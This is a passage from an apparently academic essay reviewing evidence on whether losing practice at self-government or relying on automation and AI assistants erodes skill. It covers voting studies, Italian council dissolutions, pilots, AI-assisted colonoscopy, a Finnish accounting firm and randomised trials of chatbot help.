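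The rain study has weaknesses too. The estimated effect of rain on turnout is stable only after the researchers adjust for each county's long-term trend. Midterm elections don't provide a second test, because rain made no difference to turnout in most of them.

Compulsory voting lets researchers approach the question from the other side, since a law can require people to vote for years and then stop requiring it. The Swiss canton of Vaud had such a law for part of the twentieth century. Bechtel, Hangartner and Schmid (2018), in *Compulsory voting, habit formation, and political participation*, found that it raised turnout in federal referendums by 30 points. That increase disappeared soon after voting became voluntary again, as did some small increases in related forms of participation. In an earlier version of the paper, Bechtel and colleagues describe the law as long-standing and severely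 sanctioned.

In a milder case, the Austrian state of Carinthia made voting in national elections compulsory in 1986, and national legislation ended this in 1992. Neighbouring Salzburg never had such a rule. Gaebler, Potrafke and Roesel (2019), in *Compulsory Voting and Political Participation*, compared 65 municipalities within 30 kilometres of the border between the two states. Compulsion raised turnout by about 3.5 percentage points, even though turnout in the area was already around 88 percent and the authorities seldom enforced the fines. After the rule ended, the difference in turnout across the border returned to its pre-1986 level, and the researchers found no later effect in elections up to 2017.

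The Austrian result can be reconciled with the rain study, but the Vaud result is harder to reconcile. If the Carinthian gain of about 3.4 points had faded at the slowest rate that the lower American estimate allows, with 60 percent surviving from each election to the next, it would have been worth 2.0, 1.2 and 0.7 points in the three elections after abolition, or about 1.3 points on average. Gaebler and colleagues estimated an average of −0.2, with a margin of error of about 1.6 points either way, so a habit of this strength is only just within that margin. In Vaud, 60 percent of the 30-point increase would have been 18 points, which would have been easy to detect.

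One explanation is that rain and compulsion affect different people. Rain keeps home people who were almost indifferent about voting. For them, pB + D is only slightly larger than C, so a small rise in D from having voted last time can decide whether they vote again. Compulsion brings in people who are far from wanting to vote. Their D might rise by just as much, but not by enough to make them vote once the threat of a fine is gone. Compulsory voting could therefore form the same habit without raising turnout after the fines end.

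The other explanation is that it matters whether people chose to vote. Someone who votes by choice can conclude that she is the sort of person who votes, but someone who votes to avoid a fine has no reason to think so. Gaebler and colleagues found some support for this in survey data, where compulsory voting tended to crowd out people's own motivation to take part in politics. However, the comparison rests on only nine Austrian states, four with compulsory voting and five without. Social influence between neighbours might account for the size of the American estimate, but it can't explain the conflict, because a compulsory voting law also affects everyone in a place at once.

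Voting by choice probably leaves a moderate habit, while compulsory voting leaves very little. Jury service is also compulsory, yet it changed the jurors. The court only forces them to attend, but once there they have to argue for hours with strangers about whether to convict someone, whereas a reluctant voter can fill in a ballot paper in two minutes without thinking. If this is why the jurors changed and the Swiss voters did not, a council could not keep its members in practice merely by requiring them to sign off a budget drawn up by a machine.

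### Denmark's merged municipalities

Studies of people losing practice at self-government are rarer, because governments don't often take it away. A mild loss occurred in Denmark in 2007, when the central government merged 239 municipalities into 66 larger ones and left 32 as they were. Residents of the merged municipalities still elected a council, but they shared it with many more voters and had fewer seats to stand for.

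Lassen and Serritzlew (2011), in *Jurisdiction Size and Local Democracy*, used surveys from before and after the reform to compare the change in residents' internal political efficacy in the merged municipalities with the change in the others. This removes both lasting differences between the two groups and any national trend. Earlier research compared people in small towns with people in large ones, but people who enjoy local politics may choose to live in small towns. The reform avoids this problem because residents ended up in a larger municipality without moving. Lassen and Serritzlew concluded that the increase in size caused a "sizeable" fall in internal political efficacy.

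Loss of practice is one possible cause, but distance and unfamiliarity are more plausible. A resident of a large municipality is less likely to know a councillor, sit on a committee or see her objection change anything. But the second survey took place within four years of the mergers, which seems a short time in which to forget how to judge a public question. In that time the town hall may have moved, the councillors are new, and the budget covers places the resident has never visited. She may be right to feel that she understands local politics less well than she used to, because she no longer knows whom to call or what the issues are. She can regain that knowledge without relearning any skill.

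People should get used to a new municipality over time, whereas atrophy should get worse the longer they go without practice, so later measurements should help to separate the two. *When municipalities become larger* (Hansen and Hjelmar, 2015) examined the same mergers two years and six years after they took effect. With a few exceptions, citizens' assessments of their local democracy had hardly changed at either point. This gives no sign of a growing problem, although the researchers advise caution about the six-year results. It also does not contradict the earlier finding by Lassen and Serritzlew, who studied how people judged themselves. A resident can lose confidence in her own grasp of politics while thinking that the new council does a good job.

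### Italian councils under commissioners

Italy sometimes suspends local self-government. A 1991 law allows the national government to dissolve a municipal council that has links to organised crime. The police investigate in secret, the state's representative in the province reports to the interior ministry, and the president signs a decree. The mayor, the executive and the council then lose their posts, and unelected commissioners run the municipality for a year or two until new elections. For residents, this is close to full delegation of local decisions.

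In *Trust Issues*, a preliminary draft, Albertini and Ghisletta (2025) compared 268 dissolved municipalities in central and southern Italy with 2,847 that had never lost a council to such a decree. They measured turnout at provincial, regional and national elections, but not municipal ones, because a dissolution also affects who stands for the council, which could itself change turnout. Turnout fell by about 2 percentage points within a year of a dissolution and stayed lower for at least six years, long after the commissioners had left.

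Albertini and Ghisletta think lost trust caused this drop in turnout, although it also fits Tocqueville's fear that people lose the habit of politics once someone else governs them. Their best evidence is that turnout also fell by about 1.5 points in municipalities bordering a dissolved one, which had kept their own councils and so lost no practice. Residents there had also heard that criminals had got into local government. If that news lowered turnout by 1.5 points in the neighbouring municipalities, the suspension of the council can account for about half a point at most in the dissolved town, and probably less, because the scandal must have been more shocking where it happened.

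Italian councils are also dissolved for ordinary reasons, such as the death of the mayor or a mass resignation, and an administrator takes over in these cases too. Albertini and Ghisletta found no significant change in turnout after such dissolutions. This is further evidence against lost practice as the cause, but it is not decisive because these administrators generally stay for a shorter time. After mafia-related dissolutions, there were signs of distrust: more people cast blank ballots, and votes moved away from the political side that had controlled the dismissed council.

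Albertini and Ghisletta also consider whether turnout fell because criminals had less control over it. Mafia groups buy and coerce votes, so turnout might fall when a town gets rid of them, and that fall would be partly welcome. Albertini and Ghisletta doubt that this explains the whole effect, because turnout fell more in larger and better-educated municipalities, where such control is probably less common. They also don't think that active citizens moved away, because the number of registered voters did not change.

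One way to test whether a period without self-government harms a town's political class is to look at the people who take office afterwards. *Organized Crime, Institutions and Political Quality* (Daniele and Geys, 2015) did this for more than 1,500 southern Italian municipalities between 1985 and 2011. Politicians who took office after the commissioners left had on average three to four months more schooling than otherwise expected. The difference was about a year for mayors and aldermen, who have most of the power. Dissolutions unrelated to organized crime had no such effect.

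The obvious explanation is that the mafia had less influence, or none. Bribes and threats from criminals discourage people with better prospects elsewhere from seeking office, so more able candidates run once the state drives the criminals out. The interruption itself may have done some harm, but not enough to cancel this benefit. Years of schooling are also a crude measure of political ability, since a newly elected lawyer may be bad at bargaining.

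Daniele and Geys also found that 71 percent of local politicians in the four regions they studied left local politics within five years. Newcomers therefore already largely governed these towns, so a gap of a year or two in self-government destroyed less experience than it would have in a council full of veterans. This turnover also means that either politicians learn the job quickly or many of them never learn it well.

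Civic life outside the council did not decline either. Buonanno, Ferrari and Saia (2024), in *All is not lost*, used an Italian rule that lets taxpayers assign half a percent of their income tax to a non-profit organisation at no cost to themselves. After a mafia-related dissolution, the share of taxpayers who assigned this money to voluntary associations rose by around 30 percent, with the increase building gradually over the years. Buonanno and colleagues thought it more likely that visible law enforcement had encouraged residents than that residents had transferred their trust from the council to charities. Under either explanation, residents had not become indifferent to public life, even though fewer of them voted. However, signing a box on a tax form takes much less skill than running an association.

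### Emergency managers in Flint

Michigan law allows the state to take authority away from a city's elected officials and appoint an emergency manager when the city is in serious financial trouble. In *Power, politics, and participation*, Nickels (2016) studied how this affected local democracy in Flint, using public documents, news reports, fieldwork in the summer of 2015 and 35 interviews.

The takeover benefited some residents and burdened others. It also made the usual ways of taking part, such as lobbying the council, much less useful because the council had no power. Nickels found that opponents responded by building what she calls "new pathways to power" outside the institutions that the state had taken over. These residents had lost the power to decide but kept their skill at organising, and may even have improved it because they now had a reason to practise.

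There are good reasons not to generalise from Flint. It is a car-making city with a long union history, so many residents had probably learned to organise well before any manager arrived. A study of how opponents organised also can't show how many other residents withdrew from politics. The residents had an extraordinary grievance, lead in their water, and an identifiable, unelected person to oppose. An automated system that balances the budget every year and offends nobody would be much closer than an emergency manager to the mild administration that Tocqueville feared, and Flint provides no evidence about how people would respond to one.

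The financial results of takeovers can't show whether elected officials lost any skill either. *Decree or democracy?* (Singla, Spreen and Shumberger, 2023) compared eight state takeovers with similar local governments also in financial distress. Emergency managers increased reserves and improved the annual budget by cutting spending, but long-term assets declined, and overall financial health did not improve significantly in the long run. A council that struggles after regaining control may have forgotten how to budget, or it may have fewer assets than before.

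### How large and how lasting

The effects on turnout are modest. Deliberating on a criminal jury raised turnout by 4 to 7 points, but only among infrequent voters, while the Italian council dissolutions lowered turnout by about 2. Albertini and Ghisletta note that average turnout at parliamentary elections in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has fallen by more than 10 points since about 1980. Those countries governed themselves throughout, so something else reduced turnout much more than the temporary loss of a town council did.

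Some of these effects last. The jurors' higher turnout was an average over about five years, and the Italian decline was still present after six. But the Italian decline, the most lasting effect of losing self-government, also has the clearest rival explanation, the scandal. The studies therefore provide some evidence that practice draws people into politics, but very little that losing practice drives them out.

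None of the studies measured political skill, so a serious loss of ability could have gone unnoticed. The researchers counted votes, asked people how competent they felt, looked up politicians' schooling and examined tax returns. They didn't test whether former jurors weighed the evidence in a new case better than other people, or whether Danish residents could find a mistake in a municipal budget as well after the merger as before it.

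The interruptions were also short. Italian commissioners stay for a year or two, and most of the adults they govern have already lived through years of local politics. Researchers might find atrophy in such places, but not a failure to acquire skills. To study that, they would need a place that outsiders had run for so long that people old enough to hold office had never seen a local council make a decision. The closest research concerns democratic capital, the experience of democracy that whole countries build up over decades.

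## Pilots, doctors and accountants when the automation is switched off

Researchers who study pilots, doctors and accountants can take the automation away and measure how well people work without it, which the researchers who counted votes in Denmark and Italy could not do. Their studies are therefore the most direct evidence that relying on automation can weaken a skill. But none of the skills is political, so the value of the evidence depends on how closely navigating an aircraft or calculating a company's tax resembles governing a town.

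### What the machine leaves for people to do

The worry predates most of the evidence. In *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper mainly about industrial plants, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation can make the operator's job harder. Designers automate a plant because they consider operators unreliable, but they can automate only the tasks they know how to specify. The operator is left with the rest, which is usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

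Taking over from an automated system requires skills that the operator no longer practises. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while a novice overshoots in one direction and then the other. Bainbridge argued that an experienced operator who has spent a long time only watching may become a novice again. He will also have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual, even though his own skill has declined.

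To diagnose a fault, operators need to know how the plant behaves. According to Bainbridge, people recall such knowledge quickly only if they use it often, and they acquire it only by using it and seeing whether it worked. They retain little from classroom teaching without practice. She noted a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on operators who had learned the work by hand, and that later generations could not be expected to have the same skills. The first generation's skills may atrophy, while later operators may never acquire them.

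Watching the machine is no easier, because the operator has to check decisions that the computer was installed to make better than he can. Bainbridge concluded that the operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable. Requiring him to keep a written log doesn't guarantee attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A council that requires a signature on every page of an automated budget may run into the same problem.

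Her "final irony" is that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on operator training, because their operators so rarely have to step in. She argues from other people's studies and reports no experiment of her own. Later research on pilots supports her claims about thinking skills better than her claims about manual ones.

### How quickly people stop checking

Bainbridge expected operators to stop watching a machine that had worked well for a long time. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, found that this could happen after about 20 minutes. They had 40 people operate a simple flight simulator on a personal computer in four half-hour sessions. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand, while an automatic routine watched the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The participants were supposed to catch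 the malfunctions that the routine missed.

The automated routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were substantially worse than the others at noticing its failures. But when participants had nothing to do except watch for malfunctions, they caught them very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability varied.

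The participants could therefore still spot a malfunction, but they had turned their attention to the steering and the fuel. Councillors also have other items on their agenda, and they would have little reason to check an automated budget if its quality never changed. Deliberately adding mistakes to keep them alert would be a poor solution, because Bainbridge warned that operators stop trusting a system that fails too often.

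### Sixteen airline pilots in a simulator

Researchers have to remove the automation to find out whether people lose skills as well as attention. In a 1971 experiment, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency, kept them from flying at all for four months and tested them again. The pilots' hand-eye skills, such as scanning the instruments and moving the controls, lasted well. Their ability to recall procedures, picture the aircraft's position and recognise abnormal situations deteriorated significantly.

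Airline pilots, by contrast, fly constantly but leave much of the work to computers. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a full flight simulator at a NASA research centre. The pilots had flown an average of nearly 18,000 hours, about three-quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer. This computer stores the route, tracks the aircraft's position and steers it to each point in turn. A second pilot, working for the researchers, carried out routine tasks on request but gave no advice.

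The pilots flew first with the autopilot, then by hand while a display showed them which way to steer, and finally by hand using only the basic instruments. Many airlines let their pilots practise this way now and then, but only two of the 16 pilots said they ever switched everything off. Even so, they mostly flew well. During the arrival, they missed 1 of 48 course assignments and 5 of 48 altitude assignments when using only the basic instruments, and the differences between the three conditions could have been due to chance. They did less well during the missed approach, the busy phase in which a pilot abandons a landing and climbs away. In one of the two hand-flown conditions, they strayed more than ten knots from the assigned speed in 12 of 32 cases.

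Navigation went much worse. The researchers took away the flight management computer and asked the pilots to find their way with radio beacons, a skill they had all learned early in training but no longer practised. Fifteen of the 16 tuned the beacon correctly and 15 reached it, so they still knew how to use the equipment. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. Seven were miles off when they reached or announced the point at which they should abandon the landing, six flew the wrong heading afterwards, and three descended below the minimum safe height. Four read aloud from their chart an instruction to descend, then did not follow it. Only one pilot completed the exercise without such an error.

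The researchers also secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument faults, then introduced three faults. Nearly every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but many did not investigate properly. When one altimeter gave a false reading, five pilots did not check the working altimeters elsewhere in the cockpit, and all five strayed from their assigned altitude. When one heading indicator was wrong, only nine pilots identified the problem.

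To measure attention, an experimenter asked the pilots about every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight. They were thinking about something else 20 percent of the time with the flight management computer on, compared with 5 percent when they navigated by beacon. Pilots who daydreamed more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56, where 1 would be a perfect match), but daydreaming was not linked to hand-flying errors. Casner and colleagues concluded that pilots may keep their navigation skills if they follow along mentally while the computer works, and lose them if they don't. Designers intended cockpit automation partly to give pilots more time to follow the progress of the flight, but some pilots spent that time thinking about something else. This gives some reason to doubt that councillors relieved of budgeting would think about larger questions.

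It isn't certain that the pilots had lost any skill, because nobody had given them the same test before they began to rely on the computer. The best evidence for a loss is that they navigated poorly but still flew well by hand, whereas generally poor pilots should have done both badly. The link between daydreaming and poor navigation is weaker evidence, since a careless person might daydream more and navigate worse without ever having been better.

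Many pilots may never have fully learned fault-finding. Casner told Inside Science that the pilots were fairly good at noticing problems but less good at investigating them, and that "we're not really teaching" how to investigate them. Thirteen of the 16 said their early training had covered puzzling instrument readings thoroughly, but those who still practised with such readings at their airlines did no better than the rest. Hansman, an outside expert quoted in the same article, thought 16 pilots was a reasonable number for such an expensive experiment, but it is too few to establish how common these weaknesses are.

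Volz and Dorneich's *Evaluation of Cognitive Skill Degradation in Flight Planning* (2020) included what the 747 study lacked, a comparison group that always worked by hand. They analysed which thinking skills flight planning requires, then had people do planning calculations five times, at two-week intervals. A second group used an automated aid, and a third alternated between the two methods. However, the experiment covered only eight weeks with a newly learned calculation, which is very different from using a flight computer throughout a career.

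### What Air France 447 shows

People often cite the crash of Air France flight 447 as proof that automation has made pilots forget how to fly. The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 when ice blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift. The crew never recognised the stall, and the aircraft hit the Atlantic a little over four minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

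The accident fits Bainbridge's description closely. The automation worked until conditions became abnormal, and then a confused crew had to take over a task they hardly ever performed. But the French investigators, who published their final report in 2012, also found that the two co-pilots had received no training in flying by hand at high altitude or in dealing with unreliable airspeed readings there. This is a failure to acquire skills rather than atrophy. The stall warning also misled the crew, because it stopped when the measured speed became very low and could start again when a pilot correctly lowered the nose. Investigators cannot find out how the same crew would have flown after a career with less automation.

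Casner and colleagues staged a similar failure in a simulator by blocking the system that measures airspeed. Fifteen of the 16 pilots followed the false readings until the stall warning went off, and half of them set it off between 4 and 13 times. However, 14 lowered the nose after the first warning, the first step in recovering. Pilots who had daydreamed more during the session tended to set off more warnings, with a correlation of 0.76. So more than one crew has had trouble with false airspeed readings, although the simulator pilots recovered and knew that no lives were at risk.

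### Colonoscopies in Poland

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Some clinics use AI software that marks suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines what happened when doctors who had become used to such software worked without it.

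Four Polish centres introduced the software in late 2021 as part of a trial that switched it on automatically on some days and off on others, so the same doctors continued to do some examinations unaided. Budzyń and colleagues compared unaided examinations from the three months before the software arrived with those from the three months after, leaving out the first 100 examinations at each centre to give the doctors time to get used to it. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

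Before the software was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 percent. Afterwards, working without it, they found them in 145 of 648, or 22.4 percent. The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so the real fall could be quite small or could exceed ten points. With the software on, the rate was 25.3 percent, lower than the doctors' unaided rate a few months earlier, although chance could explain that gap. If the fall in unaided performance is real, earlier trials may have overstated the software's benefit, because they compared assisted examinations with unassisted ones by doctors who may already have been relying on it.

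Other measures changed less. The average number of adenomas found per patient fell from 0.54 to 0.43, which could be chance, and the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change. Detection rates fell most at the two centres where they had been highest. This may be because the best doctors had the most skill to lose, but Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that unusually good results also tend to be followed by more ordinary ones even when nothing has changed.

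Critics mainly worry that other things changed along with the software. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study, including those done with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggested that tired or hurried doctors might have missed more adenomas whether or not they had ever used AI. Data on how long each doctor spent withdrawing the camera could have helped to test this, but the study had none. Zhou (2025) considers this gap important in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review of the study.

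Zhou's larger worry is that the two groups of patients differed. The second group included more men, who have more adenomas, but it was also slightly younger, and younger people have fewer. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for both and still found the odds of detecting an adenoma were about 31 percent lower after the software was introduced. Zhou thinks unmeasured differences probably remain. She also notes that the detection rate was low to begin with, compared with the US target of 35 percent, so the result may not apply to doctors there.

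Even if the software caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubted that someone with more than 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that the doctors might have changed their habits instead. The researchers similarly suppose that doctors who rely on the software become less motivated, focused and responsible when they have to decide without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when the software was on, and another in which doctors found fewer breast cancers on X-rays when they expected a computer to help. In both cases the doctors may have been looking less carefully. The distinction makes no difference to a patient whose adenoma is missed, but a clinic might correct a habit with a reminder and would need retraining to restore a skill.

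The study is still important because it followed real patients. In a comment reported by Scimex, Omer Ahmad of University College London called it the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling. Budzyń and colleagues want a randomised crossover trial, in which each doctor would work for one period with AI and another without it, in random order. Such a trial could rule out a change in national screening policy as the cause.

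They also call for research on less experienced doctors, who risk failing to acquire the skill in the first place. A randomised trial by Lau and colleagues (2024) tested whether the same software helped trainees find adenomas, not how it affected their learning. To study learning, researchers would need to plot each trainee's unaided detection rate against the number of examinations done, and compare trainees who learned with the software to those who learned without it. If the first group's unaided detection rate levelled off lower, the software would have held back their learning, even if they had all performed well while using it.

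### An accounting firm loses its software

The closest case to the imaginary council that lost its budget system is a Finnish accounting firm. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes how its accountants relied on a program that managed clients' fixed assets, such as buildings and vehicles. A company that buys a lorry spreads the cost over several years in its accounts, but Finnish tax rules can require a different schedule. Accountants must track the difference for every asset, and small errors can build up for years until nobody can trace them. The program tracked these differences and filled in the tax forms. In 2015 the firm's managers, who wanted one standard system for everything, replaced it with general accounting software that could not do this work.

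The 2018 paper says the firm had used the program for over a decade, but *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), a fuller study of the same firm, says seven years. The later study draws on 25 interviews with 16 people, most of them at the firm. The researchers were asking about automation in general and did not expect to hear about lost skills, so they are less likely to have suggested the idea to the people they interviewed.

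While the program was running, the accountants left the calculations to it and no longer followed what it was doing, although it could explain each step. One of them often stopped listening in training sessions on changes to the law, because the program would take account of the changes anyway. The accountants sent its reports to the tax office without checking them, and when the tax office had questions, one accountant copied the program's suggested answer. The firm had made one accountant responsible for keeping her colleagues' knowledge up to date, but this did not prevent the decline.

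The accountants discovered what they had lost only after the program was gone. When the firm was choosing the new system, they couldn't say which features they needed because they didn't know everything the old one did. The firm left out one feature that someone had dismissed as a luxury, but that feature had recorded the differences between the accounting and tax schedules. One accountant recalled that it took a year to notice that nobody was recording them. Councillors could make the same mistake if an automated budget had always included a payment that none of them knew was necessary.

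Both atrophy and failure to acquire the skill occurred among the accountants. One had done the work by hand before the program arrived, had partly forgotten how, and had to relearn it. Another had never done it by hand and had to learn it for the first time. This accountant told the researchers that people don't get to the bottom of such things once they are automated.

The case also complicates Mill and Tocqueville's claim that responsibility teaches people to judge well. The accountants were legally responsible for their clients' tax reports and could, in extreme cases, go to prison for misconduct. But they stopped checking the reports because the program was reliable and the tax office rarely complained. Responsibility seems to teach people only when they think something might go wrong. Similarly, a councillor who must answer to voters for an automated budget may feel little need to study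 it if earlier budgets caused no trouble.

The accountants recovered much of what they had lost. They studied the regulations, worked out the old program's logic by copying its forms into spreadsheets, and wrote manuals for one another. The firm paid for courses and bought advice on difficult cases from the company that had made the program. Their manager disliked the change but thought it might be a healthy return to basics. A town whose supplier had gone bankrupt would have no such advice and only four months, whereas the accountants were still working on the problem well over a year after the switch.

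The case is limited as evidence of lost skill. The researchers interviewed people about their abilities but did not test them, and only three of the 2018 paper's interviewees had used both systems. The accountants were also annoyed at losing a program they liked, so they had a reason to stress how hard the work was without it. But the missing records don't depend on anyone's opinion of their own competence.

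### From the cockpit to the council

These occupations differ from governing in ways that affect how people learn, how they forget, and how soon anyone notices.

| | Airline flying | Colonoscopy | Fixed-asset accounting | Governing a town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Within seconds or minutes | Little, since a missed growth may stay hidden for years | After months or years | After years, and mixed with the effects of the wider economy |
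| Frequency | Every flight | Many times a year | Throughout the year | One budget a year, with other decisions in between |
| Right answer | The assigned course, height and speed | A growth is an adenoma or it isn't | Mostly set by law | Often in dispute |
| Who has the skill | Two pilots | One doctor | A small team | Councillors, officials and residents together |

Slow feedback makes a loss of skill harder to notice. A pilot on the wrong heading soon finds out, but a council that has become bad at forecasting revenue can blame the economy for years, and sometimes the economy is the cause. But slow feedback also means there may be less skill to lose. If people learn by seeing whether their decisions worked, as Bainbridge argued, councillors may never have learned much from writing budgets whose effects they could not see, so automating that work would take away little useful practice.

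Councillors also get far less practice than pilots. The pilots kept their hand-flying skills because they had practised until flying by hand was automatic, whereas a councillor who has served two four-year terms has dealt with about eight budgets. Her budgeting skill is therefore unlikely to last in the same way, although simple routines such as chairing a meeting or moving an amendment may. A weakened council could look competent because its meetings would still be orderly, much as the 747 pilots tuned the beacon correctly and then lost track of where they were.

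Political skill is hard to measure because there are no agreed right answers, but this may also help councils, because disagreement gives people a reason to check the machine's work. None of the accountants stood to gain by finding a mistake in the program's reports, but an opposition councillor can use a mistake in the budget against her opponents. Complacency may therefore set in more slowly in a divided council than in an accounting firm, provided the opposition has the time and skill to read the draft budget. This is a guess, since none of these studies had rivals check the same machine.

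A council can also draw on several people's skills, but the accounting firm's experience shows that this may not help if they all rely on the same program and lose practice together. It also shows that groups can recover by sharing what each member still knows. A town could get help from neighbouring towns, unless they had lost the same skills by using the same system.

The studies of thinking skills apply to politics better than the studies of manual skills, mainly because governing requires almost no manual skill. The mental tasks that gave the pilots trouble have close counterparts in local government. A finance officer must track where the town stands against its plan, notice a figure that doesn't fit, compare it with an independent source and decide what to do next. A councillor who accepts a revenue forecast without asking for last year's tax receipts behaves much like a pilot who follows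 a faulty altimeter without checking the working one.

These results apply to only some of the political skills. Pilots and accountants work towards goals that someone else has set, whereas a council has to decide whether the town should have a swimming pool at all. None of the tests involved persuading people who disagreed, and the pilots' assistant had orders not to offer advice. The evidence therefore applies best to overseeing, including officials' reviews of machine recommendations, and to the parts of judging a public question that involve checking facts and forecasts. We can infer little from it about deliberating or bargaining. A councillor who has let a machine write the budget for ten years may be unable to find the error in it but still be very good at persuading colleagues to vote for a swimming pool.

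## Randomised trials of AI assistants, on reasoning and on politics

Nobody assigned the pilots, doctors or accountants to their automation at random, so something else may explain how they performed without it. The Polish doctors, for instance, may have found fewer adenomas because their clinics had become busier. A randomised trial assigns the machine's help by chance, so the groups should be alike in other respects. If the group that had help does worse after it stops, the help is the likely cause. Researchers have run several such trials with AI assistants. Those that tested people afterwards without the assistant used arithmetic, reading, programming and puzzles. Studies of political tasks have mostly measured what people knew or how they felt about the process.

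### Ten minutes with an assistant

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. In the first, participants worked through 15 fraction problems. About half had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had given it each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. After about ten minutes the assistant disappeared without warning, and everyone did the same last three problems alone. Pay did not depend on correct answers, and participants could skip any problem.

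People who had used the assistant solved 57 percent of the last three problems on average, compared with 74 percent in the control group. They also skipped 20 percent of these problems, compared with 11 percent in the control group.

Much of this gap may come from how the researchers chose whose results to count. To leave out people who could not do fractions, they dropped anyone who had solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems. This removed 43 of 163 people from the control group but only 6 of 191 from the assisted group, where someone who could not add fractions could copy three answers from the sidebar and stay in. The assisted group therefore kept most of its weakest members, while the control group lost them.

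A rough calculation shows that selection alone could account for the whole gap. If weak participants were equally common in both groups, about 44 of them remained among the 185 assisted people whose results counted. Suppose, as an extreme case, that those 44 solved none of the last three problems. The other 141 must then have averaged about 75 percent, as good as the control group.

Liu and colleagues designed the second experiment, with 667 people, to avoid this problem. Everyone first did three easy problems alone, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed all three or failed an attention check. This removed about 12 percent of the assisted group and 13 percent of the control group. The control group also had a sidebar, which showed solutions they had already seen and disappeared when the assistant did. The gap shrank to 71 percent against 77, which is small but unlikely to be due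 to chance. The difference in skipping, 10 percent against 7, could easily be chance.

In the third experiment, 201 people answered reading comprehension questions from practice material for an American college entrance test. Those who had used the assistant for the first five questions answered 76 percent of the last three correctly, compared with 89 percent in the control group. Of the three experiments, this one is the closest to politics, because councillors and residents have to read a lot of documents.

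Ten minutes with a chatbot cannot have made participants forget the fractions they had learned at school. Some of the drop in performance came from reduced effort. In each experiment, the extra skipping could account for up to about half of the gap between the groups, if people would have solved every additional problem they skipped. Careless answers and the control group's practice on the earlier problems may account for some of the rest.

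Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people gave up more easily. Instant answers may change people's sense of how long a task should take, so that working alone feels slower and harder. People who never struggle with a problem also don't find out what they can manage. Either way, the participants resemble the councillor who could write a good budget but has come to think of it as the machine's job. But a councillor has more reason to try, because voters may punish her for a bad budget, while these participants lost nothing by skipping a fraction problem.

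### Answers, hints and who asks for them

After the second experiment, participants with the assistant said how they had used it.

| Group | Share of the assisted group | Problems solved afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Asked mainly for answers | 61% | 65% |
| Asked for hints or clarification | 27% | 76% |
| Did not use the assistant | 12% | 89% |
| Control group, no assistant | – | 77% |

Only access to the assistant was randomised. Participants chose what to ask it, so the results do not establish that asking for answers does harm and asking for hints does not. People who asked for hints may have been more diligent or more interested in fractions, and would then have done better on the last three problems anyway.

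The result for people who ignored the assistant is a reason not to read the table causally. They worked without AI, as the control group did, yet their solve rate on the final problems was 12 percentage points higher. The most likely reason is that they were better at fractions or tried harder. The groups had not differed reliably on the three problems they did beforehand, but those were easy and too few to measure ability well. Liu and colleagues also say that the comparison is not necessarily causal.

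Research on political chatbots has the same difficulty. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, point out that randomly assigning people to talk to a chatbot shows the effect of being assigned to it, but does not by itself show the effect of what they discuss, because that depends partly on the person. To find out whether hints are safer than answers, researchers have to randomly assign people to receive one or the other.

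Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested AI chatbots with schoolchildren in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms at a Turkish high school had four 90-minute mathematics sessions in the autumn of 2023. One group practised with textbooks and notes. Another also had a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third had a tutor version that gave hints and withheld the answer.

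KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48 percent more practice problems than the textbook group, then scored 17 percent worse on a test without it. Students with the tutor solved 127 percent more practice problems but did only as well on the test as the textbook group. Because students were assigned to the tutor at random, this is much better evidence for hints than the comparison among Liu's participants. But in both chatbot groups, the practice results overstated how much students had learned. A town that judged new councillors by the budgets they wrote with an assistant could overestimate their learning in the same way.

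### Learning a new skill with help

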